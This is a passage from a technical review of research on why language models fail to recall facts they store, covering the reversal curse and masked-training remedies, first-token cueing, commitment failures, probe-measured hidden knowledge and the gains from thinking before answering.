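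The tendency also appears without fine-tuning on invented people. The researchers repeated the test on the original chat models with real celebrities, all of whom the models could identify from a description, and names were the subject in 90.9% to 98.0% of the recalled facts. English sentences about people usually start with the person, though, so this may partly reflect how models write rather than how they choose. A measurement of attention inside two Llama-2 models gives some further support, since names influenced the choice more than descriptions did in the middle and later layers.

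This preference for names was hard to train away. Models trained only on description-first facts stayed near chance on multiple-choice questions even when the number of passes over the training text rose from three to 20. Adding multiple-choice questions about a second group of invented people helped with that group but not with the original one. Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting all training documents to put names first may work best. That would help with multiple-choice questions, but it would be a bad choice for open naming questions, on which name-first training scored almost zero in their own results.

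### Making the name a target

If the trouble is that P(name | description) is missing from the loss, the obvious remedy is to add it. One way is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them from the words on both sides. Hiding the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" trains the model to produce it from the description that follows, so the sentence doesn't need to be reordered.

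Lv and colleagues tested this with GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to fill in blanks or to predict the next token. They fine-tuned two sizes of the model on facts about the invented celebrities, always putting the name before the description. The models trained to fill in blanks named 88% and 74% of the people from their descriptions, while those trained on next-token prediction named none. Since each comparison used the same model and the same facts, this is good evidence that the training task matters.

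They also devised a similar method for Llama models, which normally process text only from left to right. During training, the model could use the words on both sides of each token, and it had to restore a random 15% of tokens that the researchers had hidden. Reverse accuracy rose from zero to 68% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 72% for the 13-billion one. When the description came first in training and the question gave the name, however, the method made the right description more probable but hardly increased the number of correct answers. Accuracy on a more practical task, solving school maths problems backwards, rose only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

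To study more closely what makes such training work, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two kinds of masked training. In one, a model such as BERT, an older design that reads in both directions, filled in hidden words. In the other, Gemma-3 4B was given a passage with some words hidden, followed by the full version, and was trained to predict each next token of the full version. As in their tests of ordinary training, they tested the models on the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one direction during training.

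On the invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4% and Gemma 45.0%, while models trained the ordinary way had scored near zero. On comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", BERT scored 60.2% and Gemma 16.7%. On the simplest artificial facts, small models trained from scratch scored 100% and 99.5%. BERT and Gemma differ in size, design and earlier training, so their scores don't show which kind of masking is better.

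The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that came first in the sentence. Reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three tests. The model had to be trained to produce the name from the rest of the sentence. Hiding other words and letting the model read in both directions were not enough.

Gemma's result also clarifies what "the objective" means in this debate. Gemma was still trained on next-token prediction, but the hidden copy put the description before the name, so the ordinary loss included log P(name | description).

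### One fact or two entries

Masked training might lead a model to store a fact once, in a form it can use in either direction, or to add a second entry for the reverse question. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of a second entry. They compared the model's internal states just before it answered a forward question and its reverse, and found them far apart. They also trained a simple classifier on the difference between two states to tell whether the states came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. The classifier couldn't distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact in Gemma, and in the BERT-style models it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same entity.

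This evidence is suggestive at best. The distances are averages over only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it would have missed a more complicated link between the two directions. The states were also measured just before the answer, when one is about to produce a film and the other a person, so they would probably differ even if both answers came from the same store.

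Editing experiments with masked diffusion models suggest the same thing. These models generate text by filling in blanks over several steps, and they can use the words on both sides of each blank. Guo and colleagues traced how two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, retrieve a fact. In the first layer, attention brings the wording of the relation into the tokens of whichever entity is visible. The next eight layers then look up the answer using that entity as the key, whether it is the name or the other entity.

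Earlier editing methods, designed for left-to-right models, changed the forward answer in LLaDA and Dream but not the reverse one. Guo and colleagues' method writes an entry for each direction, and it raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Because the method trains the reverse direction explicitly, these results are stronger evidence that the models store two separate entries than that the method gets them to infer the reverse.

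This seems at first to conflict with the explanation in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, which relies on shared storage. The paper starts from a gap in the usual account. Training on "A is B" with A hidden teaches a model to fill in "___ is B". A reverse question has the form "B is ___", with the clue on the other side of the blank, so training on the first form does not necessarily help with the second.

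According to the paper, a masked model's support for A can be the product of an entry Y[A, B], which records how strongly B suggests A, and the attention weight from the blank to B. In most modern models, word position affects attention but not the stored entry. Training on "___ is B" strengthens Y[A, B], and the question "B is ___" uses the same entry, provided that the blank still attends to B. The reverse link, from A to B, is a separate entry, Y[B, A], so the theory is compatible with the evidence for two entries.

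The researchers tested this in a one-layer model trained on pairs of letters that always appeared in one order. Its reverse accuracy was 34% to 56%, depending on the length of the text, while a left-to-right model scored zero. They then changed how the model represented position, keeping the training task the same, and the methods ranked in the order the theory predicts. In texts of ten tokens, a method that mixes position into the stored content gave 11.5%, the common method RoPE gave 43.1%, and ALiBi, which leaves the comparison between the two words unchanged and only adds a bonus or penalty for distance, gave 99.8%.

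Larger diffusion models showed the same advantage. After fine-tuning on one direction of facts from T-REx, a collection of facts about real entities, LLaDA answered 81.5% of reverse questions and Dream answered 35.0%. Three left-to-right models, including the recent Qwen-3.5 4B, scored no more than 2.8%. On the parents and children of celebrities, the diffusion models scored between 44% and 54%, and the left-to-right models scored at most 16%. Dream began as a left-to-right model, which may explain its weaker result on T-REx.

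The proofs cover only one layer and make an idealised assumption about attention. They also don't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or how it avoids reversing statements that shouldn't be reversed.

### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* keeps left-to-right training and adds seemingly uninformative sentences to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", without ever stating the reverse fact.

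The idea comes from a theory of a one-layer model, whose weights can be pictured as a square table with wives and husbands along both sides. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fills the quarter that leads from wives to husbands. In the quarter that leads from husbands to wives, every wife ends up equally likely for every husband, which is the reversal curse. The identity sentences fill the other two quarters, which link each person to themselves. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to settle on the simplest table that fits the data (in this model, the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's complexity). Once the data includes the identity sentences, the simplest table also links each husband to the right wife. The proof assumes that the model internally represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of".

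The researchers tested the idea on a real language model by fine-tuning Llama-3.2 1B on 100 random pairs of names. Reverse accuracy, which was zero without the added sentences, rose to about 50%, averaged over three runs. That is a striking result for training that never says who Bob's wife is, but it depended on several details:

- The plain form, "The name of Alice is Alice", failed completely. The researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat the forward facts six times.
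- The model first learned to copy, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. It did this almost every time early in training, and the habit never fully disappeared.
- Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but only 10% for names of three tokens.
- A training setting that penalises large weights had to be in the right range. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.15 cut accuracy from 55% to 12%.

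The successful wording helps to explain the result. The training data included "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and "The name of Bob is Bob", so the model could learn to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike. The sentence stating that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice makes "Alice" the right answer to a question about a wife, and the model could then extend that answer to Bob's wife. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the name has to be a target of prediction. The bridge looks limited for now as a remedy for naming questions, because a full name usually takes more than two tokens and a description is harder to restate than "Alice's husband".

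### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations of the reversal curse. The table sets them beside the change that each predicts should help.

| Explanation | Why the name is hard to reach | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The loss has no term for the name given the description | Predicting earlier words from later ones, with the same text |
| Data order | The text puts names before descriptions | Adding text with the description first, with the same objective |
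| Training dynamics | Gradient descent settles on weights without a reverse link, though other weights would fit the text equally well | Changing what gradient descent favours, with the same facts in the same order |
| Representation | The model represents an entity differently when it reads the name and when it produces it | Tying the two representations together, with the same text and objective |

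The first two are halves of one explanation. Next-token training teaches the model to predict later words from earlier ones, and the order of the text determines which words those are. The evidence for this is strong, because changing either the training objective or the order of the text can restore the missing direction. Lv and colleagues changed the objective, and Berglund and colleagues changed the order by using facts that put the description first.

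Models might instead fail because they don't know how relations reverse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families. For most families, the training text stated each relation in both directions, so the models could learn that "father" and "son" are inverses. For the test families, the text said that A was the father of B but never that B was the son of A.

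Under the right training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of questions such as "Who is the son of A?" The training text had never stated that B was the son of A, but B came after A in both the text and the answer. Accuracy dropped sharply when the question reversed the order of the names. Given "A is the father of B" in the prompt, the models could complete "B is the son of…" even for new names, so they had learned how the relation works but still couldn't recall a stored fact in reverse order. With 200,000 training families, accuracy on questions that kept the original order fell below 5%, apparently because a model of fixed size could no longer remember the individual facts.

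Order and objective together explain why training doesn't directly teach the reverse link, but not why the link fails to emerge anyway. In the one-layer proofs, the cause is training dynamics. The identity bridge supports this explanation, since adding apparently empty sentences changed the result without changing the objective or reversing a fact. The representation account has less direct support. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* reports that Wang and Sun proposed that models hold inconsistent and entangled representations of the same concept. The drop from nearly 100% to 10% as names got longer would fit their proposal, because a model must assemble a long name from several tokens when reading it but produce it one token at a time. The drop would also fit a simpler explanation, that long answers offer more chances for error.

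*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* tested a model that forms a single internal state for each sentence, so that later predictions depend less on word order. In reversed father–son sentences, this model preferred the wrong name less strongly than GPT-2 did, but it still didn't prefer the right one. The prompt contained the fact, so the experiment can't show how models retrieve facts from their weights.

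Two experiments would help distinguish between these last two explanations. The first would tie together the representations a model uses to read and to produce a name, then train the model on name-first facts in the ordinary way. If it could then answer reverse questions, the case for the representation account would be much stronger. The second would train a model on facts in both orders, erase each fact in one direction, and test whether the model could still recall it in the other. If recall got worse in both directions, that would suggest the model had stored the fact once. If the model could still recall the fact in the other direction, that would be much better evidence for separate entries than the distance between internal states.

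## Answers a model can complete or rank first but does not produce

A multiple-choice question supplies whole names, so a model can answer it correctly without producing any part of the right one. A smaller hint comes closer to testing recall. Sok and colleagues gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them write the rest. With this hint, 13 of the models correctly answered 40% to 50% of the questions they had previously gotten wrong.

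An effect this large suggests that many errors come from a wrong first token rather than a missing fact. But giving the model the first token also narrows the possible answers, so the model might use it to guess.

### One token of help

In a method called First-Token Cueing, the researchers first recorded each model's unaided answer, taking the most probable token at each step. They then placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the response and had the model continue from there. The instructions and the five worked examples in the prompt stayed the same.

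When an answer is only one token long, the cue reveals all of it, so the main results cover only answers of at least two tokens. This removed about a tenth of the English questions and left around 12,000, a mix of trivia and real search queries. Most of the answers were people, places, organisations, works or things, and few were dates or numbers.

The table shows the smallest and largest model in each of the three families tested.

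| Model | Questions answered wrongly without the cue | Wrong answers corrected by the cue | Right answers spoiled by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 93.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 66.6% | 44.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 85.0% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 32.3% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Larger models made far fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. Only the three weakest models fell below 40%.

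A correct first token could spoil a right answer. One likely reason is that the cue always came from a single approved wording, so a model that would otherwise have written an equally good alternative had to switch. Models also sometimes continued past the end of the answer. On the excluded one-token questions, where the cue was the whole answer, Llama-3.1 8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River" and "Cow" into "Cowpox".

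Starting the response for the model does not by itself improve accuracy. Starting it with a random token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, starting it with the most probable wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by less than one point.

The researchers also tried supplying more of the answer. For Llama-3.1 8B, supplying the first token corrected more errors than all the longer openings corrected beyond that. In the largest model of each family, 15% to 19% of errors remained even when the researchers supplied the full answer. Since those responses already contained the right words, the remaining errors must come from unwanted additions or from the grading, which another language model did. In a check of 200 responses, the grader never accepted a wrong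 answer that followed a cue, but it rejected some right ones.

### Whether the model had considered the right start

A model that picks the wrong first token might have given the right one a decent probability or almost none. Sok and colleagues separated these cases by listing the model's candidates, the most probable first tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

They then continued every candidate to a full answer and counted an error as recoverable if any of these answers was right. A real system has no answer key for choosing which continuation to keep, so this count is an upper limit on what a model could gain by choosing better among its own candidates.

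| Model | Right start among the candidates | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue | Recoverable from the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes | 43% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | No | 57% | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Yes | 41% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | No | 59% | 44.6% | 22.6% |

(A candidate could lead to a right answer even in the "No" rows, because some answers have an alternative form that begins differently.)

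When the right start was among the candidates, the cue mostly led to a choice that the model could have made without it. In the "No" rows, which are harder to interpret, the cue corrected 40% to 45% of the errors, nearly twice as many as choosing the best of the model's candidates would have.

The pattern was similar when the researchers ranked tokens by probability. Averaged over the 16 models, the cue corrected 65.5% of errors in which the right token ranked second to fifth, and 30.3% of those in which it ranked below the top 1,000. Either these models stored many answers whose first token they gave almost no probability, or the cue itself supplied much of the information they needed.

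### What the first letter gives away

Someone who knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics but hears that the host city starts with "P" will probably guess Paris. A model could do the same, so a correct answer after the cue might show only that it knows some famous cities.

Part of the gain surely comes from this kind of information. In English, longer first tokens produced larger gains. The cue helped less in Russian, where the first token was often a single letter.

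If the cue helped only by giving away the answer, it should help most when it fits only one answer. Sok and colleagues tested this on questions where the right start was not among the candidates. The cue beat the best candidate by about 8 points when only one answer in the dataset began with it, by 10 to 16 points when two to 20 answers did, and by almost nothing when 21 or more did. The drop at 21 or more is what one would expect if the information in the cue mattered. The test is weak evidence, though, because a cue that is unique in one dataset may also fit many names outside it.

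The researchers' *crossed-cue control* is a better answer to the objection. It compares a right start with a wrong start that is about equally informative. Suppose one question asks for the host of the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another for the host of the 1908 Olympics (London). The model gets each question twice, once with "P" and once with "L", so each letter is right for one question and wrong for the other.

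This arrangement controls for the effects of particular tokens, such as "Leon", which tends to lead to "ardo" whatever the question is. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date, and used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's candidates. In the main comparison, they also required that the model's probabilities for the two starts differ by at most a factor of about 2.7.

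Models changed their original answer about as often after a wrong start as after a right one, so a changed answer does not show that the model recognised anything. Llama-3.1 8B, for instance, changed its answer on 78% of questions after the wrong start and 74% after the right one.

The difference was in how confidently the model continued, which the researchers measured by averaging entropy over the rest of the response. Lower entropy means more confidence.

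| Model | Questions | Right start continued more confidently | Accuracy without a cue | Accuracy with the more confident start | Accuracy with the right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

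Chance would give 50% in the third column, and with this many questions luck can't explain the difference. Models must have some stored information that favours the right start, beyond knowing which openings are plausible for that type of answer. The accuracy figures are low partly because they require an exact match with an accepted answer.

How much they know is less clear. If a model always favours the right start when it knows the answer and otherwise favours either start at random, a score of 66.7% means that it knew the answer to a third of these questions, and 60% means a fifth. Real knowledge is unlikely to divide so neatly, but by this calculation a model that scores 60% to 67% is far from recognising the answer most of the time.

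Llama-3.1 8B continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on two-thirds of the questions but reached an accepted answer on fewer than a third. Partial knowledge could explain some of this preference. For example, a model that knows only that a painter was Dutch might continue "Jan" more confidently than "Giu". Matching the probabilities of the two starts should remove much of this effect, though perhaps not all.

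The answer types are also a weak point because a language model assigned them and nobody checked its labels. One type, "thing", covers a quarter of the questions. When the researchers matched Llama-3.1 8B's questions on narrower types, the share of pairs in which confidence was higher for the right starts fell only from 72.2% to 68.8%, so loose matching probably isn't a large part of the explanation.

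Comparing the cue with reasoning gives some further evidence beyond the control. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that Llama-3.1 8B and 70B could correct by reasoning in at least one of 16 attempts, and 27% to 34% of their other errors. Both methods may simply work best on easy questions, but reasoning gets no hint from the answer key, so the overlap makes it more likely that many of the corrected errors were recall failures. It doesn't show which ones, because a single right answer after a cue could still be a good guess.

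### Why the model keeps its own wrong start

If models continue the correct start of an answer more confidently than a wrong one, software could perhaps find the correct start by trying many and keeping the best. Sok and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1 8B. For each letter from A to Z and each digit from 0 to 9, they took the most probable token that began with it and let the model finish the answer. They then used the model's own scores to choose one of the 36 answers to each question.

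At least one of the 36 was correct for 64.2% of the questions, while the model's ordinary answer was correct for 50.0%. Choosing the answer with the highest total probability raised accuracy only to 52.2%. *Beam search*, a standard method that tracks several partial answers at once, reached 53.0%.

An answer's total probability is a poor guide to whether the model knows it, because the total includes the probability of the first token, where the model went wrong. In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of Australia starts "Sydney" with probability 0.6 and "Canberra" with probability 0.02, and gives the rest of each name a probability close to 1. The total probability of "Sydney" is then about 30 times that of "Canberra".

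Scoring only the tokens after the first doesn't solve the problem either. It corrected more of the answers that had begun with the wrong character, but it also replaced many right answers, and overall accuracy fell to 45.7%. The model may be confident in a continuation because it has recognised the answer, or only because few names start that way.

The model's own start is also an unusually strong alternative to the right one. On questions where the model had begun with the wrong character, it continued the right one more confidently than the median alternative 82.7% of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong character only 39.9% of the time. This is consistent with the crossed-cue result, because in that experiment the model had given both starts a similar probability, whereas here the right start was compared with the one the model had rated most likely.

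A plausible reason is that the most likely first token usually begins an answer that is itself strongly linked to the question. Sydney is a famous Australian city, which makes the rest of its name more likely as well as the first token. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing the right start will need evidence from outside the model, such as a search result.

### How a wrong token can beat a more probable answer

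A model can give the right answer more probability than any other and still not produce it, because that probability may be split among several ways of writing the answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Each could begin an accepted name for the building, and together they had about half of the probability. But "Mos", the start of "Moscow", had 0.312, more than any one of them, so the model wrote "Mos".

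The researchers added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted answer. When the total was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong, they called the error a *commitment failure*. Among nine Qwen and Llama models trained to follow instructions, commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 47% in the largest Llama model (70 billion parameters).

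Only about a fifth of the commitment failures began with a wrong token, so this is weaker support than it seems for the idea that models go wrong at the first token. In the other four-fifths, the first token could have begun the right answer and the model went wrong later. For example, it wrote "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith, so a first-token cue of "Adam" would not help.

In the largest Llama model, 10.2% of errors began with a wrong token even though the right answer had substantial probability. In the First-Token Cueing study, the cue corrected a much larger share of the same model's errors, 46.7%. The two studies used different questions and grading, but the comparison suggests that in most of the errors the cue corrects, the start of the right answer had little probability.

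The four-fifths figure also needs some caution, because the probability of "Adam" includes the model's support for every Adam. A model that was going to answer Adam Levine all along would count as having considered Adam Smith. In just 7.4% of errors in the First-Token Cueing study, the model had already chosen the exact token that the cue would supply. At least some of the difference between the two figures arises because that study looked only at the main wording of each answer, while Yeom and colleagues counted all accepted wordings.

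Grading may explain more of it. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it didn't contain one of the accepted strings. By this method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.7% on a sample from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two of the English question sets used for First-Token Cueing. When a language model graded the answers in the First-Token Cueing study, the same Llama model scored 90.9% on TriviaQA and 54.0% on NQ-Open. Prompts and samples differed, but a score below both suggests that string matching rejected many correct answers. Such answers would look like commitment failures, since they begin correctly and have substantial probability. They would also become more common as models improve, so they could account for part of the rise from 16% to 47%.

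Instruction training apparently makes large models put more probability on a single first token, whether it is right or wrong, so random sampling has less chance of finding the right one. The researchers measured the probability of the wrong first token in cases where the right answer was also among the model's candidates. In instruction-trained models, it rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In versions without that training, it stayed near 0.30 at every size.

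### Right answers among the likely tokens

A simpler approach is to measure the share of questions for which the right answer is among the model's k most probable next tokens. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this measure Hits@k. In their example, a model answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington State but also gives "Olympia" a high probability.

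On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama-3 8B scored 17.2% when only the top token counted, 57.9% when the top five counted, and more than 80% when the top 50 counted. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that models store far more facts than their answers reveal.

The scoring rule is too loose to support that conclusion. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer. The token "Olymp" would match Olympia even if the model was about to write "Olympus", and "John" would match everyone called John or Johnson. Among 50 or 100 tokens, some will match by accident. The researchers argue that Hits@k must measure real knowledge because it ranks models differently from ordinary accuracy, but accidental matches could also change the ranking. Applying the same rule to wrong answers of the same type would help show how often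 such matches occur.

Their other experiment avoids this problem by making the model produce an answer. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure", and the researchers blocked the tokens for that reply. On questions about the most common DBpedia entities, Llama-3 70B's score rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. The other Llama and Qwen models gained between 1.2 and 7.5 points. So the models had been replying "unsure" to some questions they could answer correctly, though for most models not very many. With Llama-3 8B, more than half of the DBpedia responses were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative, and blocking "unsure" raised its score by only 3.8 points. A model that can no longer abstain will presumably also give more wrong answers.

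### Ranking an answer first without ever writing it

These measurements are all based on what a model is likely to write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used the model's internal states instead. They found that for some questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but a score computed from its internal states ranked that answer above every wrong one.

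Their definition of knowledge is based on ranking. For each question, take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and give each answer a score. Knowledge of the fact is then:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. K depends on how the answers are scored, so the same model can have one K based on its output probabilities and another based on its internal states. If the internal K is higher than any K that can be computed from the outputs, the difference is *hidden knowledge*.

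The researchers tested three ways of scoring from outputs:

- the probability that the model would write the answer
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability of the reply "correct" when the prompt shows the model an answer and asks whether it is right

For the internal score, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state after it has processed a question and an answer, and estimates whether the answer is right.

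In one real example, Gemma-2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
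| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, the probe shows perfect knowledge, even though it gave "Volvo Buses" slightly less than an even chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8%. The definition requires only that the answers be in the right order, not that the model's internal states clearly mark the right ones as true.

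The full study used about 1,700 questions for each of three models. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these facts are hard to guess and have one definite answer. Each question gave one name and asked for another, but nobody recorded which name came first in the training text. The results therefore can't show whether models have more hidden knowledge on reverse questions than on forward ones.

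The researchers drew 1,000 answers at random for each question and had a language model grade them. If the listed correct answer was missing, they added it by hand. The probe ranked answers better than any of the three output scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type, with an average relative gap of 40%. (If the best output score ranked half of the pairs correctly, a gap of that size would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly.)

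The gap was 14% for Llama-3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma-2 9B. Asking the model to judge a supplied answer was always the best of the output methods, so this can elicit some of what a model fails to write. For Llama, it accounted for most of the difference between the probe and the probability of writing the answer.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the hand-added correct answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. This share falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the correct answer a probability below 1%.

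Random scores would sometimes rank a right answer first, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the 9%. For the questions about spouses, the researchers' figures work out to more than 200 graded answers per question for each model, and a random score would rank one particular answer first among 200 only 0.5% of the time. Some questions had fewer competing answers, so chance would put the right answer first more often on those.

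These cases limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Taking the most probable token at each step gave an average accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. No practical system could do this, but the increase shows that better selection can't help much when the right name never appears.

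Gekhman and colleagues suggest that later training may concentrate probability on one answer, leaving correct alternatives too unlikely for the model to produce. They didn't test this, but it fits the finding that instruction training makes models commit more firmly to a wrong start.

### What the probe might add

A probe is a trained model, so it could learn facts from its own training examples. If those examples included the fact that a certain author wrote a certain book, the probe could rank that author first even if the language model had not stored that fact, so the ranking would not show what the language model had stored.

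Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this mainly through their choice of data. They trained the probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For relations between two people, such as marriage, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question. The probe was linear, so it could only add up the numbers in the internal state with fixed weights.

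To check whether the training examples contained anything useful for the test, they trained other classifiers on the same questions and answers but gave them only the words, or the model's representation of each token before any processing. These classifiers scored between 95.6% and 99.9% on the training examples but about 50% on the test, the same as guessing. The probe, which used the model's internal states, scored 64.0% on the test. Facts memorised from the training examples would have helped the other classifiers too, so this is good evidence that the probe's advantage came from the language model.

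A probe might also learn to detect whether the model knows something about the question, without learning which answer is right. To reduce this risk, the researchers trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer. For each question, they paired the model's correct answer with a wrong answer sampled from the same model, so the probe had to tell the two apart. They didn't test whether the usual ways of training a probe would have done worse.

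This design also helps rule out the possibility that the probe had merely learned to favour likely answers. In the training examples, the model wrote the right answer by default, and the wrong answer came from more random sampling. A probe that favoured likely answers would therefore have ranked the never-written answers near the bottom, but this probe sometimes ranked them first.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores had no comparable training, and better prompts might narrow the gap. The definition compares the internal score with every possible output score, but the experiment could include only three. A better probe, on the other hand, might widen the gap. The 40% figure therefore applies to particular methods and models, and does not measure the share of facts that a language model knows but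 does not output.

### Larger and closed models

None of these tests covers the largest closed models. Sok and colleagues, Yeom and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues each tested models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question.

The main obstacle is access to the model. A probe needs the model's internal states, and measuring commitment requires the probabilities of many possible next tokens. First-Token Cueing needs less access, but the tester must be able to write the beginning of the model's response. Having to sample and grade 1,000 answers per question also kept the *Inside-Out* experiments small.

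It is hard to predict from the available results how larger models will behave. The cue corrected a similar share of errors in models from about 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it to help larger models too. Hidden knowledge shows no clear trend with size. Qwen3-32B had a relative gap of 12.5%, close to the 14% of the much smaller Llama-3 8B, while Gemma-2 9B had the largest gap of all. Differences in training may matter more than the number of parameters.

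Calderon and colleagues found recall failures in GPT-5 by comparing its answers to different questions. OpenAI could also test whether GPT-5 would complete a name from its first token, or has internal states that rank the name first, but outsiders mostly cannot.

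## How thinking before answering recovers a name

*Thinking* is text that a language model generates before its final answer, either because it was prompted to or because it was trained to. Thinking helps with arithmetic because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. Models also recall facts such as the name of a band or a king more often when they think first, even though recalling a name involves no intermediate results.

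Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input. If q is the question and c is the text that comes before the answer, the probability of an answer a is an average over all the texts the model might write:

P(a | q) = sum over c of P(c | q) × P(a | q, c)

Thinking helps when the model tends to write text that makes the right name more probable. Writing any text gives the model more computation before it must produce the first token of a name. The text can also put related facts into the input. The model can also write a possible name and then recall what it knows about that person, which turns a reverse question (from facts to a name) into a series of forward ones (from a name to facts).

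### How much thinking adds

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off. The weights are the same in both settings, so any difference must come from how well the model uses what it stores. They asked 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers from EntityQuestions. For each question they drew up to 100 answers and recorded how often at least one was right.

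Thinking raised this figure for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as the number of answers grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the figure nearly doubled in some cases. If thinking only raised the probability of answers that were already likely, the gap should have closed with enough answers.

In Calderon and colleagues' data, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 15% of the facts they didn't encode. They therefore ruled out more varied answers, which would produce more lucky hits in 100 tries, as the main cause of the gain in their data. Breaking a question into steps doesn't explain the gain either. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more with the rest, although there were too few to compare precisely.

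In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) made several models answer without thinking first. On trivia questions, this lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 60.1% to 45.2%. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell only from 12.7% to 11.8%, probably because it stores too few of the answers for thinking to help much.

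### Computation without content

Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of computation alone by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones, but the repeated sentence adds no information about the question. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

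| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

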